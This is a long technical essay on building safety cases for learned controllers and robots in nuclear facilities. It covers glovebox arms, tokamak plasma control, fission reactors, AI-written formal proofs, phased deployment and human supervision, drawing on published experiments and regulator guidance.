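If a crane moving at speed v stops instantly, a load suspended on a cable of length L swings forward by about v√(L/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.2 metres per second with a 5-metre cable, the load swings about 140 millimetres. In a fusion machine, where designers expect gaps of 10 to 20 millimetres around a blanket segment, that swing could cause the collision the stop was meant to prevent.

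In an ideal model, the crane can avoid the swing by slowing down steadily over one period of the pendulum, about 4.5 seconds. It travels 45 centimetres in that time, so the monitor has to act at least that far from an obstacle. If something unexpected appears 20 centimetres away, neither response is safe, and the crane would have had to travel more slowly from the start.

The radiation robot's Emergency Retrieval mode has a similar problem, because the robot halts where it has just measured critical radiation. Its electronics continue to absorb radiation, and anyone who goes to fetch it may also be exposed. Benjumea and colleagues want a later version of their safety system to guide a robot back to a door along a stored route.

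Such a response requires working wheels, working sensors and a clear path. Engineers must also verify much more software than they would for a relay that cuts the power. A dutyholder could keep the relay as a last resort, but would have to show that it acts only when continuing to move would be worse than stopping.

### Proofs written by AI

The Safe-ROS proofs cover simplified versions of short programs. Proofs about complete programs have traditionally taken experts years, but AI is greatly reducing the effort. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an AI system that studies existing code, writes specifications and proves theorems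 with almost no human work. The system produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three sets of real code and found bugs in a drone autopilot.

A dutyholder could therefore ask for a proof about the exact program that a monitor runs, and for a new proof after every change. For Safe-ROS, this would mean verifying the Python interceptor itself, and perhaps the software that carries its messages. The independent team that ONR expects could also produce its own proof, using a different tool. Anderson and Dennis concluded in 2023 that the software for their robot boat could not be verified well enough, partly because of the state of the tools. That part of their objection is now weaker, though the nuclear industry would still have to accept the new tools.

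These proofs also have limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude's proofs cover 239 specified ways of running the libraries, with inputs below 64 megabytes, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing a built-in check. A monitor with the same guarantee could avoid all these failures and still apply a 5-centimetre rule to a robot that needs 6.

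Engineers could ask for a stronger proof that the robot always stops in time, but it would depend on figures they would have to supply for the delay and the braking rate. Letting one AI model write the program, the specification and the proof is also risky. If the model misreads the hazard analysis, the same mistake may appear in all three, and the proof will still succeed.

Littlewood and Rushby's bound shows roughly how much a proof of the code helps. Suppose the 5% doubt about the speed limiter consists of 1% for mistakes in its code and 4% for wrong assumptions about the brakes and sensors. Removing all doubt about the code would improve the bound from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 2,500. Halving the doubt about the brakes and sensors instead would improve it to about 1 in 3,300. As proofs become cheaper, the dutyholder may therefore gain more by using the savings to measure the brakes.

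## Learned control of fusion plasmas and fission reactors

A robot arm can often brake and hold still while people decide what to do, but the plasma in a tokamak can't be paused this way. If its controller stops working, the plasma may hit the wall within a few hundredths of a second. Researchers have nevertheless run real tokamaks with learned controllers, most of them trained on a plant model of the plasma, the coils around it and their power supplies. Fission reactors respond more slowly in normal operation and are easier to shut down, but a failure can do far more harm.

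### What a tokamak controller does

Magnetic coils hold the plasma away from the vessel wall. Thousands of times a second, the controller reads magnetic sensors, calculates how the plasma has moved or changed shape, and adjusts the coil voltages. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it keep its heat but makes it unstable, because a small upward movement produces a force that pushes it further up. In a simulated machine resembling MAST Upgrade, a British tokamak, *Praxist* (2026) puts the doubling time of such a displacement at about 1.5 milliseconds. At that rate, a one-millimetre displacement grows to five centimetres in less than nine milliseconds.

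A plasma that escapes control may disrupt, meaning it suddenly loses its heat and electric current. The heat can melt the wall, and the changing currents put large forces on the vessel. Research machines keep operating despite disruptions. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that 95 of 251 pulses in one campaign on EXL-50U, a Chinese tokamak, ended in a disruption, and that loss of vertical control caused 77% of those disruptions. ITER will not be able to tolerate a disruption rate close to that. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) warn that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage ITER's plasma-facing surfaces.

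### Plasma shape on TCV

The first learned controller to operate the full set of control coils ran on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced several conventional controllers with one network of about 266,000 weights. The network converted some 90 magnetic and current measurements into voltage commands for 19 coils, 10,000 times a second.

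The network learned by trial and error in a simulator, with 5,000 copies usually running in parallel for one to three days. The simulator calculated the currents in the coils and vessel, and the balance between the plasma's pressure and the magnetic forces on it. It described the plasma's interior with simple curves instead of modelling how heat and current spread through it. The team varied the curves' settings and the plasma's electrical resistance from run to run, without giving the controller the values. The ranges came from past experiments, so they are better founded than a developer's guess. The simulator also included sensor noise and delays.

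Degrave and colleagues knew that the simulator modelled certain conditions poorly, so they ended the run with a large negative reward whenever the simulated plasma entered one of them. The controller learned to avoid those conditions, and they call this technique "learned-region avoidance". They also used it for a hardware fault that the simulator did not reproduce. TCV's power supplies sometimes stick at zero output when a coil's current changes direction, so they penalized currents near zero, and the controller learned to push the current through zero with a higher voltage.

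This resembles an operating domain but is weaker than a safety case needs. The penalty only discourages the controller during training, and nothing in the finished network stops it from entering a forbidden region. The penalty also works only for weaknesses the team already knows about.

The network was trained in a simulator and ran on TCV without further training. In the main test, which lasted about 0.9 seconds, the root-mean-square error was 0.62 kiloamps in the plasma current and 0.75 centimetres in the position of the plasma's edge. The team had aimed for 5 kiloamps and 2 centimetres. In a more stretched plasma, where a displacement would double in about half a millisecond, the root-mean-square edge error was 1.6 centimetres. The method also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 0.2 seconds. The error figures are averages, so they would not show a brief, much larger error,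 and the edge position is an estimate that is typically accurate to about a centimetre.

When the team specified only a steady position and current, the controller produced a less stretched plasma that was vertically stable. This was sensible, but a physicist who wanted a stretched plasma would have had to include that in the reward. Degrave and colleagues say their controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions" and advise using a simpler fallback controller or an interlock on any machine that cannot tolerate disruptions.

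### Tearing instabilities on DIII-D

Seo and colleagues worked on tearing instabilities in DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect, which lets heat escape and often ends in a disruption. Simulating this from first principles is too slow for real-time use, so the team trained a neural network on past experiments to predict the plasma's pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. A second network, the controller, then learned by trial and error, using the first as its simulator. The simulator was therefore a black box too, and its predictions did not show why a tear was likely.

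The controller adjusted the power of the heating beams and the plasma's shape. With P as the normalised pressure, T as the predicted likelihood of tearing and k as a threshold, its reward was

P if T < k, and k − T otherwise

With the threshold k set to 0.5, the controller earns 2 points for a plasma with a pressure of 2 if the likelihood is 0.4, but loses 0.1 points if the likelihood is 0.6. The controller therefore learned to raise the pressure until the likelihood came close to the threshold.

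The plasma lasted until the planned end of its steady phase with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, but disrupted with the most cautious threshold, 0.2. The model correctly predicted the instability 300 milliseconds beforehand, and the controller responded correctly by trying to reduce the beam power, but the power was already at a minimum that the operators had set for another reason. The training had not included that minimum. A robust barrier for the glovebox arm fails in the same way if the motors cannot move the arm back as the rule requires.

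Another pulse under the learned controller disrupted after an unrelated loss of control over the plasma current. Earlier in the session, before the learned controller was in use, all but one pulse had disrupted. The improvement is encouraging, but it comes from a few pulses in one session. Seo and colleagues also report that the likelihood of tearing stayed just below 0.5 in their best pulse. That figure comes from the model used to train the controller, so the plasma's survival is better evidence.

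The prediction also depends on the accuracy of the sensors. A 10% error in the measured density changed the predicted likelihood by about 20% on average, enough to raise a safe-looking 0.45 to 0.54.

### What experiments have added since 2025

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, used a simulator that includes the flow of heat, which the TCV simulator left out, but their first controllers still trained on plasmas that cooled during each run. When one faced stronger heating than in its reference pulse, it kept the plasma centred but let the outer edge move much closer to the wall. The team then trained new controllers on measured temperature and density profiles, scaled up and down over a wide range. These kept the shape within about 1.5 centimetres of its target, and changes in heating no longer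 visibly moved the plasma's centre. The team describes the range of training conditions as the domain where a controller is robust, and expects less precise control outside it.

In the EXL-50U experiments, Xing and colleagues reconstructed the plasma's response from measurements of real pulses. To match two recorded pulses, they had to multiply the simulated vertical position by 2.6 in one case and 2.3 in the other, and add noise. Without this correction, the simulated plasma in the second pulse tended to swing widely or escape control, although the real one had not. An operator cannot determine the factor needed for the next pulse from one fitted to a finished pulse.

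Xing and colleagues' controller nevertheless held the real plasma steady in more than ten pulses, for a fraction of a second each time. In seven of them, the team compared 0.1 seconds of learned control with the preceding 0.1 seconds of conventional control. Both controllers usually had an average error of 1 to 5 millimetres, and the learned one used lower coil voltages. In one pulse, the learned controller kept running while the plasma current was falling, and its tracking became visibly worse. The team attributes this to a mismatch between the model and the changing plasma.

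Shutting down a plasma means reducing its current, and this phase is hard to simulate and prone to instabilities. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used 311 past shutdowns, only five of them from the high-performance plasmas they cared about, to train a model that combines physics equations with neural networks. They then used reinforcement learning to plan each shutdown in advance and entered the plan into TCV's ordinary control system, so no learned controller made decisions during the pulse.

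One planned shutdown failed because a small error in the plasma's distance from the inner wall made it much more unstable. The team added such errors to the training and planned again. On the last day of the experiment, all four pulses reached the target current, including two with a starting current 20% higher than before. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nine pulses are too few for firm statistics. But engineers can examine a plan before anyone runs it, and they think this use of learning suits safety-critical machines better than real-time control.

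The British approach also limits what the network does. The controller on MAST Upgrade relies on tables of how each coil current affects the plasma's shape. Engineers calculate these tables before a pulse, and they become less accurate as the plasma changes. In *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, Ross, Holt and colleagues (2026) trained networks on more than a million simulated plasmas to recalculate the tables during the pulse. The existing controller stays in place, so engineers can still see why it issued a command. A follow-up with the same main title (2026) reports an experimental demonstration on MAST Upgrade.

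Controllers can also learn from recorded data. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026) uses this approach at DIII-D. ITER has no such records yet, so *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) relies entirely on simulation. It trains a controller with one model of heat flow in an ITER-sized plasma, then tests it with two others and with different plasma settings. The paper concludes that control remained robust.

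That is a useful check, but the real plasma may differ from all three models, and the simulation did not include the response of the coils and heating equipment. Choi and colleagues also added a constant error to the measured energy of the plasma and found that the controller responded appropriately, which in this test means that it brought the faulty reading back to its target. If the sensor reads 15 megajoules too high and the target is 300 megajoules, a controller that works perfectly leaves the real plasma at 285, because it cannot detect the sensor's error.

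### Proofs and probabilistic guarantees

Formal verification has covered only small parts of this problem. In *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation*, Rizqan, Hole and Gretton (2025) examined a network that predicts the magnetic field inside a plasma. The network has three layers of 20 units and is not a controller. They used a verifier to check whether the predicted magnetic centre could lie outside a small expected region as the plasma became more stretched. They found no such case within the range of shapes used in training, but several well outside it.

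As printed, the search skips the strip between −0.02 on the vertical scale, the lower edge of the expected region, and −0.05, where the search below that region starts. It also keeps the other shape settings fixed. Even a complete proof would have covered only the network's output, not how a plasma moves under control.

*From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) applies conformal prediction, a probabilistic method, to a tokamak control task. The controller kept the twist of the magnetic field at the plasma's edge within the required safe limit throughout the tests. Conformal guarantees require exchangeable data, which is doubtful here because, as Wang and colleagues point out, uncontrolled factors such as the condition of the wall make a tokamak's behaviour drift.

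### Controlling the power of a fission reactor

Operators control a fission reactor's power largely with rods that absorb neutrons. Most of the neutrons from fission appear at once, but in uranium fuel about 0.65% appear seconds or minutes later, and this small share makes control possible. Let r be the reactivity, roughly the fractional surplus of neutrons from one generation to the next, b the delayed share, and λ the average rate at which delayed neutrons appear. If r is well below b and the temperature stays constant, the power doubles in about

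0.69 × (b − r) / (λr) seconds

With b = 0.0065, λ = 0.08 per second and r = 0.001, the power doubles in 48 seconds. If the rods have twice the expected effect, making r 0.002, doubling still takes about 20 seconds. An error that large in a plasma model could end the pulse, but here a controller has time to detect and correct it. That margin disappears if r exceeds b. With r at 0.0075 and an average neutron lifetime of a ten-thousandth of a second, the power doubles in 0.07 seconds. Designers therefore limit how fast the rods can add reactivity, and most power reactors also lose reactivity as they heat up.

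In the 1980s, long before the current interest in learning, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a model-based digital controller on their 5-megawatt research reactor. The controller used equations like the one above to restrict rod movements, so that reversing the rods could always level off the power at its target. This method needs no neural network and is similar to the filter that slows the glovebox arm.

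Work on learned controllers for reactor power has mostly used simulators. One possible use is load-following, in which a power station varies its output with demand. After a cut in power, xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel for several hours, so the best control rod movement depends on what the reactor did earlier in the day. A controller could learn that pattern. But operators estimate the amount of xenon from a model, and its distribution can shift power from one part of the core to another while the total stays constant. A reward based only on total power would not penalize a controller for letting part of the fuel overheat.

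### What ADANES is

In July 2026, some reports described ADANES as a Chinese AI system that would run nuclear reactors. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026), for example, presents it as a plan for integrating AI safely into nuclear power. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Modern Physics (2026), however, ADANES stands for Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, a platform that includes breeding nuclear fuel. The AI proposal is a separate technical road map, "AI for ADANES", which researchers released at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July.

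*Advances in accelerator-driven advanced nuclear energy system* (2025) describes the accelerator-driven reactor as a way to transmute nuclear waste and regenerate fuel. The reactor cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own, so a particle accelerator has to keep supplying neutrons. Switching off the beam stops the chain reaction, which is a safety advantage whatever software controls the reactor.

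Predicting the power still requires an accurate model. If each generation of neutrons is 97% as large as the last, the core multiplies the accelerator's supply by 1/(1 − 0.97), or about 33. At 98% it multiplies the supply by 50, so if the model predicts 97% and the true figure is 98%, the power will be 50% higher than predicted.

Zaremba quotes a *China Daily* report that the AI design has five layers, including "physics-native world models" and control of physical systems. The Star's *‘1,000-year source’* (2026) reports that the first megawatt-scale prototype of an accelerator-driven reactor will not start until 2027, so these plans are not yet evidence that a learned controller can run one.

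### How process control differs from robot control

| | Glovebox arm | Tokamak plasma | Fission reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the physics model | Good for the arm, poor for contact and unknown items | Good for magnetic forces, poorer for heat flow and some instabilities | Good for neutrons, but conditions inside the core are partly estimated |
| Speed of response needed | Hundredths of a second near a wall | Milliseconds or less for vertical position | Seconds to hours in normal operation, much faster in some accidents |
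| Safe shutdown | Often possible by holding still | Takes time and can itself cause a disruption | Rods stop the chain reaction in seconds, but the fuel still needs cooling |
| Consequence of failure | Contamination and injury to people nearby | Mainly damage to the machine and a long repair | Possible release of radioactive material to the public |

The arm's operator can compensate for a poor model by moving the arm more slowly. A tokamak operator cannot slow an instability, but can choose a less stretched plasma or a lower current, which reduces performance. Wang and colleagues report that at JET, raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amps in one type of plasma increased the share of pulses that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

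A long record on a small machine also doesn't show that a large machine would survive the controller's mistakes, because a large machine's plasma can hold far more energy. Two of the TCV shutdowns that Wang and colleagues set out to improve had disrupted with about 4 kilojoules left in the plasma. Choi and colleagues' simulated ITER plasmas have energy targets of up to 448 megajoules, more than 100,000 times as much.

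### Why protection systems stay separate

In a fission reactor, the control system keeps the power on target, and a separate protection system shuts the reactor down if a measurement crosses a limit. The IAEA's design requirements call for preventing interference between the two, mainly because a control failure may be the event that makes protection necessary. If both systems relied on the same sensor, a fault in it could cause a dangerous power rise and keep the protection system from detecting the rise. The glovebox arm's monitor would have the same problem if it shared a camera with the arm's controller.

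Separation also lets the operator retrain the controller without justifying the protection system again, provided that the new controller does not trigger it more often or in new ways. It also keeps the protection system simple enough to analyse. For public safety, this arrangement is sound as long as cooling continues after shutdown. At Fukushima Daiichi, the running reactors shut down automatically in the earthquake, but the tsunami then disabled their cooling.

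Having a monitor hand control to a fallback controller works less well for protecting a tokamak from damage. A monitor may have time to act against a tearing instability, which Seo and colleagues' model could predict 200 to 300 milliseconds before it began. Simpler predictors may also help. The Chinese Academy of Sciences describes one based on decision trees, whose warnings people can interpret. Vertical movement of the plasma leaves much less time. If a displacement doubles every 1.5 milliseconds and the monitor reacts at 1 centimetre, a fallback controller that takes over after 3 milliseconds finds the plasma 4 centimetres off centre. After 4 milliseconds it is more than 6 centimetres off, which may be too far for the coils to correct. Equipment that injects gas or frozen pellets can then spread the heat more evenly, but this ends the pulse and only reduces the damage.

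A fusion operator can therefore give the learned controller no credit in its case for public safety, and still depend on it to protect an expensive machine from damage. To support a limit of one damaging disruption in 1,000 pulses by testing alone, the operator would need about 3,000 pulses without one, and any failure during testing could damage the machine. Much of the evidence has to come from smaller tokamaks and simulators, so its value depends on how well their results apply to the larger machine.

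Machine damage can also become a safety problem. ITER's vacuum vessel is part of the barrier that contains tritium and radioactive dust, so its safety case must cover the forces and heat from disruptions. The controller matters only for availability if the vessel can withstand the worst disruption, but if the vessel can withstand only a certain number of disruptions, the safety case depends on how often the controller fails.

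## Trial deployment and keeping the case valid

A test cell never fully matches an active glovebox, so some evidence about a robot arm with a learned controller can come only from using it in the glovebox. Where a failure could have significant consequences, ONR and the Environment Agency advise dutyholders to deploy AI in phases and build up experience. The dutyholder should decide beforehand which results would justify moving to each phase and which would require going back, because a team that is behind schedule can easily explain away poor results.

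### From the test cell to the active glovebox

For the sorting arm, the steps might look like this.

| Step | What happens | Evidence for moving on | What sends the arm back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive trials | The arm sorts non-radioactive items in a replica box | Enough failure-free runs for the claim, and a monitor that catches every deliberate fault | A hard knock, or a fault the monitor misses |
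| Parallel running | People sort real waste while the network receives the same camera images, but its commands go nowhere | Few disagreements with staff, all explained | Types of item that the trials did not include |
| Advice | The network suggests a category and a grip, and a person decides | Operators still catch errors that trainers plant | Operators accept the planted errors |
| Limited control | The arm moves light, blunt items in the middle of the box while a person watches | No more monitor stops than in the trials, and model error within its bound | An error above the bound, or stops that nobody can explain |
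| Wider autonomy | The arm handles more types of item, or fewer people watch | A separate record for each extension | The same events as for limited control |

Parallel running is a good test of classification. Suppose the network and the staff classify 2,000 items and disagree about 60. Measuring those 60 might show that the network was wrong about 45 and the staff about 15. Measuring only the disagreements would not reveal the items that both got wrong, so someone also has to measure a sample of the items they agreed on.

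Running the network while a person controls the robot is a much weaker test of movement, because each new camera image shows the result of what the person did, not what the network commanded. A network that would have let a rod drift into the window over 50 commands produces a record of 50 small proposed movements, each starting from a safe position and harmless on its own.

In the last two steps, the dutyholder should change one thing at a time. If it admits heavier items and removes the person watching in the same week, it will not know which change caused a problem. After a problem, how many steps the arm goes back should depend on the cause. If a lamp fails, the dutyholder should replace it and repeat the lighting test, but if nobody can explain a collision, it should take the arm out of the active box, because the inactive trials missed something. The arm need not reach the last step.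 If advice alone delivers most of the benefit, further autonomy may be hard to justify as ALARP.

### Thirty-five days at JET

In February and March 2024, Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, spent 35 days in the torus hall, the room that houses the JET machine. UKAEA's *Autonomous robot paves the way for future fusion maintenance* describes this as the first autonomous robot deployment in a fusion facility. Twice a day, Spot left its charging station, took photographs, thermal images or radiation readings at seven inspection points, and returned.

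Spot patrolled autonomously using map matching and route planning, not a learned controller. Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues describe in *AutoInspect* how a person first drove the robot around the hall to build a laser map. Software converted the map into a network of waypoints, which the team thinned out and adjusted by hand. On patrol, the software matched laser scans to the map, planned a path between waypoints and tried again when a path was blocked.

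The team had already run the system for 49 days in a robotics test hall.

| | Test hall, 2023 | JET, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 84 | 81 |
| Successful inspection actions | 673 of 730 | 571 of 653 |
| Minor interventions, such as editing the map | 12 | 10 |
| Serious interventions (changing or restarting part of the system) | 9 | 1 |
| "Fatal" interventions (restarting all the software or the hardware) | 4 | 5 |
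| Longest run without a serious or fatal intervention | 14 days | 15 days |

Four of the eight missions that failed completely at JET fell on a weekend when staff had deliberately disabled the robot's movement, so the 87% success rate somewhat understates its performance. Serious or fatal interventions at JET were 140 hours apart on average. (For the test hall, Staniaszek and colleagues give 78 hours, although 49 days divided by 13 interventions is about 90 hours.) But these figures include Spot's time on its charger. It was on missions for only 19.5 hours at JET, so it needed a serious or fatal intervention about once every three hours of work.

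All five fatal interventions at JET happened because a program that operators used to monitor the robot sometimes shut down all the robot's software when they reconnected. The team suspects that this also caused three of the four fatal interventions in the test hall, where nobody had identified it. The fault was therefore probably missed during a seven-week trial and still present at the real site. A dutyholder should treat an unexplained restart as a reason to stay at the current step, even if the robot works perfectly afterwards.

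The test hall did expose another fault, in the software that tracks the robot's position. It appeared only after long runs, when the processor overheated and slowed. The team fixed it before the work at JET and doubts that simulation would have revealed it. In separate work with a wheeled robot, all 120 simulated missions succeeded. The team then moved to a new version of the software and checked that in simulation too, but 5 of the first 19 missions on the real robot failed because of problems with the navigation controllers. After corrections, the next 20 succeeded.

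### What a patrol shows about a learned arm

The JET trial is useful evidence about charging, mapping, communications and how staff interfere with a robot, and most of this also matters for an arm with a learned controller. However, Spot had to avoid objects, whereas a sorting arm has to touch them. Spot could retake a missed photograph that afternoon, but if the arm tears a glove, contamination escapes at once.

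Manipulation also requires more precision than inspection. Staniaszek and colleagues compared 60 photographs of the same electronics panel, taken from about 5 metres away, and found an average horizontal shift of 54 pixels in images 1,920 pixels wide. The panel is about 1.5 metres wide, so if it filled the frame, the shift was about 4 centimetres. An inspector can still read the panel, but an arm with a 4-centimetre error could not safely work near a glove.

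The number of missions is also small. Even if none of the 81 had involved a dangerous event, the formula for failure-free tests would only support an upper limit of about 1 in 28 on the chance of such an event per mission. That limit would apply only to Spot on that route, and more patrols would not establish a limit for a learned arm.

### Sellafield, RAICo and Fukushima

The remotely operated ARGO arm at Sellafield touched objects inside active gloveboxes. Sellafield Ltd's *RrOBO* reports that the trial followed months of design and off-site testing, and that the usual glovebox operators supported it and gave feedback. The announcement does not give the number of hours, tasks or failed attempts. Sellafield Ltd concludes that the arm can now go into other old gloveboxes on the site. That conclusion is reasonable for the installation method, but each box has its own windows, gloves and contents,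 so each needs its own checks.

RAICo's latest addition, an immersive room, also supports human control by letting up to ten people walk through a digital version of a facility and see live images from remotely operated robots (World Nuclear News, *Immersive environment to accelerate UK nuclear decommissioning*, 2026). The developers forecast that it will cut the time workers spend in hazardous areas by up to 40%. RAICo's building in Cumbria also has replica gloveboxes and water tanks, which make it suitable for inactive trials of a robot arm with a learned controller.

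At Fukushima, the 22-metre arm follows pre-planned movement programs rather than a learned controller. Engineers verified the programs in repeated trials with full-size replicas. According to TEPCO, operators run them with a mouse while watching cameras and a virtual display. The arm has 10 to 20 millimetres to spare as it passes through the opening into the containment vessel. People remotely steer a separate two-armed manipulator to change the arm's tools and cameras.

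IRID began developing the technology in 2017 and handed the arm over in April 2026. Jiji Press reports that the current work inside the vessel should take about half a year and includes cutting away rails and cables with water jets and scanning the interior. TEPCO expects to start removing debris with the arm next year, probably several grams. An earlier telescopic device retrieved about 0.9 grams in two attempts.

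Japan plans to use AI-controlled robots at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Ida (2026), in *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup*, reports that the government and TEPCO will launch a consortium. 김 (2026), in the Korean article *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, expects the plan to start by the end of the year and lists survey drones, data-gathering robots and pipe-cutting arms as candidates. None of these is in service yet.

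The Fukushima arm also shows the value of a site acceptance test, which checks equipment where it will be used. The joint that jammed in July had a new drive unit, which had passed TEPCO's tests at a test centre both on its own and after assembly, and the fault appeared only on site. The engineers found it while the valve between the arm and the reactor was still closed, so they did not have to recover a jammed arm from inside.

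### How a valid case goes out of date

A safety case can become wrong without anyone deciding to change the robot. As a motor wears, the arm responds later than the plant model predicts. As a lamp dims, the camera images stop resembling the training images. A new canister may contain longer rods than any in the trials. Replacement parts can also make the case wrong, because a new camera may render colours differently and a new computer may round numbers differently or run more slowly. ONR and the Environment Agency add that an organisation's culture can change, including its attitude to defects.

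The dutyholder therefore needs a configuration record of everything the evidence depended on: the network's weights and training data, the software, the computer, the camera settings, the gripper, the lamps, the permitted waste, and the plant model with its error bound. The weights are the easiest item to keep fixed, because each time the computer starts, it can compare a digital fingerprint of them with the approved one and keep the motors off if the two differ.

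A frozen network still needs drift checks because its surroundings keep changing. Every morning, the arm could lift a standard weight, hold it in several poses and classify the same 20 reference items. Staff could compare the results with those from the first day. They could also count how often the monitor intervenes. If it stopped the arm twice in every 1,000 movements during the trials, eight or more stops in the next 1,000 would happen by chance only about once in 900 sets of 1,000 movements, so staff should look for a cause. TEPCO similarly tracks the electric current in the Fukushima arm's motors, hoping to withdraw the arm before a joint fails.

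Reference items cannot reveal a problem with waste that nobody has seen before, so the operating domain limits what the arm may handle. If the domain covers items up to 5 kilograms and 30 centimetres long, the arm should put down anything heavier or longer and call a person. ONR and the Environment Agency suggest a monitor that switches the AI to a safe or slow mode when the AI leaves its permitted range. Their participants also found there may be little established good practice for inspecting, maintaining and testing AI systems, so the first dutyholders to use them will have to design and justify many of these checks themselves.

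### Continual learning and the site licence

Two standard conditions of a British nuclear site licence would make it hard to use an arm that keeps learning. Licence Condition 22 requires the licensee to control any modification or experiment that may affect safety, and to classify it by its safety significance. An arm that updated its weights after every canister might modify itself several times a day, and the licensee would have to assess each new version before using it.

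Licence Condition 24 requires written instructions for operations that may affect safety. Suppose the instructions tell staff to stop the arm if it pauses above a glove. If the arm later learns to pause there while it checks its grip, staff will stop it needlessly. If they get used to the pauses and ignore them, they may miss a real fault.

The sandbox participants thought self-learning systems might challenge current guidance on both conditions and on the matching conditions in environmental permits. They thought a continuously learning system might serve as an aid with no safety role, but would probably be impossible to justify for safe operation.

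A licensee can still improve the arm by collecting data in service, retraining a copy of the network elsewhere and treating the new weights as a proposed modification. The old network stays in use until the new one has passed its tests. This is slower than continual learning, but the licensee always knows which controller its evidence describes.

### Fitting a heavier gripper

Suppose the operator fits the glovebox arm with a stronger gripper that is 1.5 kilograms heavier and 4 centimetres longer. This change affects several figures in the safety case, even though the industrial arm can easily carry the new gripper.

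The peak force in a collision was v√(km), which gave 50 newtons for a moving mass of 10 kilograms at 50 millimetres per second. With 11.5 kilograms, it is almost 54 newtons, which is above the limit, so the speed cap near the window has to fall to about 46 millimetres per second. If the motors brake with the same force as before, the arm also takes longer to stop, and the clearance it needs at 250 millimetres per second rises from 46 to 48 millimetres. A hard stop that kept the old gripper 5 centimetres from the window now leaves only 1 centimetre. The wrist's force sensor will also register the extra weight as a force of about 15 newtons unless someone resets it.

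| Evidence | After the change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strength tests on windows and gloves | Survives, unless the new fingers are sharper | The box is the same |
| Calibration of the instrument that measures full containers | Survives | It does not depend on the arm |
| Proof that the code enforces a speed cap | Survives, with the new cap entered | The code is the same |
| Proof about the network's commands | Survives if the weights and the range of inputs stay the same | It does not depend on the arm's weight |
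| Error bound, and proofs about where the arm can go | Redo | The arm bends, brakes and reaches differently |
| Failure-free trials | Redo | They counted the failures of a different machine |
| Camera tests | Redo in part | A larger gripper hides more of the scene |
| Recovery rehearsals | Redo | The gripper may no longer fit through the port |
| Hazard analysis and operating instructions | Review | A stronger grip can crush more items |

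If the engineers retrain the network for the new gripper, they also lose the proof about its commands. They might prefer to keep the old weights and accept slightly clumsier handling. Either way, the arm should go back to inactive trials, where the earlier results can help the team choose which tests to run first.

TEPCO went through a similar process when it changed the Fukushima arm's cameras. Irradiation tests had failed to confirm the old cameras' stated radiation resistance, and TEPCO could not get spares. In September 2025, it added tests of what operators could see through the new cameras, how well they withstood radiation and whether the manipulator could replace them. The new cameras met their specification, but the planned work will expose them to a higher dose than they are specified for, so operators will have to replace them during the job. The team also confirmed that it could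 bring the arm back even if every camera failed. In April, TEPCO (2026) planned to start work that summer, but after the problem with the joint the arm did not enter until October.

### What a human supervisor can add

A person watching the arm can help only if there is time to act. Even an attentive supervisor may need a second to notice a problem and press the stop button. At 250 millimetres per second, the arm travels 250 millimetres in that second and another 41 while stopping, a total of about 290 millimetres in a glovebox 600 millimetres deep. At 20 millimetres per second, the total is just over 20 millimetres. The dutyholder can therefore credit a person with preventing slow collisions, but preventing fast ones requires an automatic monitor. A person is more useful for finding a wrongly sorted item, because it may stay in its container for hours before anyone moves it.

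People pay less attention when little happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching a dial for rare signals missed more of them after the first half hour. A reliable arm makes this worse, because a supervisor who has seen 5,000 correct movements does not expect the next one to be wrong. The sandbox participants wanted users to begin with "a spirit of distrust", but noted that an operator may eventually have to justify overruling the AI. Tired staff will tend to agree with the AI if only overruling it requires a written explanation.

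The dutyholder can measure this by planting errors. If supervisors catch 59 planted errors out of 59, it can claim with 95% confidence that they miss no more than 5% of errors like those. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and supervisors should not know when to expect them. Planting errors also helps supervisors stay alert by giving them something to find.

People lose skills they stop using, and ONR and the Environment Agency want the hazard analysis to cover this. If an arm handles all the easy items, people are left with only the awkward ones, such as a leaking can stuck under a rod, and have no routine work to practise on. If the safety case relies on people to take over, the dutyholder has to give them regular manual work, ideally in an inactive box, and test whether they can still do it.

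Handover time limits how many arms one person can supervise. Suppose each arm stops needlessly once every three hours and takes ten minutes to restart. With five arms, the supervisor spends about 17 minutes of every hour restarting arms, and the safety case cannot rely on anyone watching the other four during that time.
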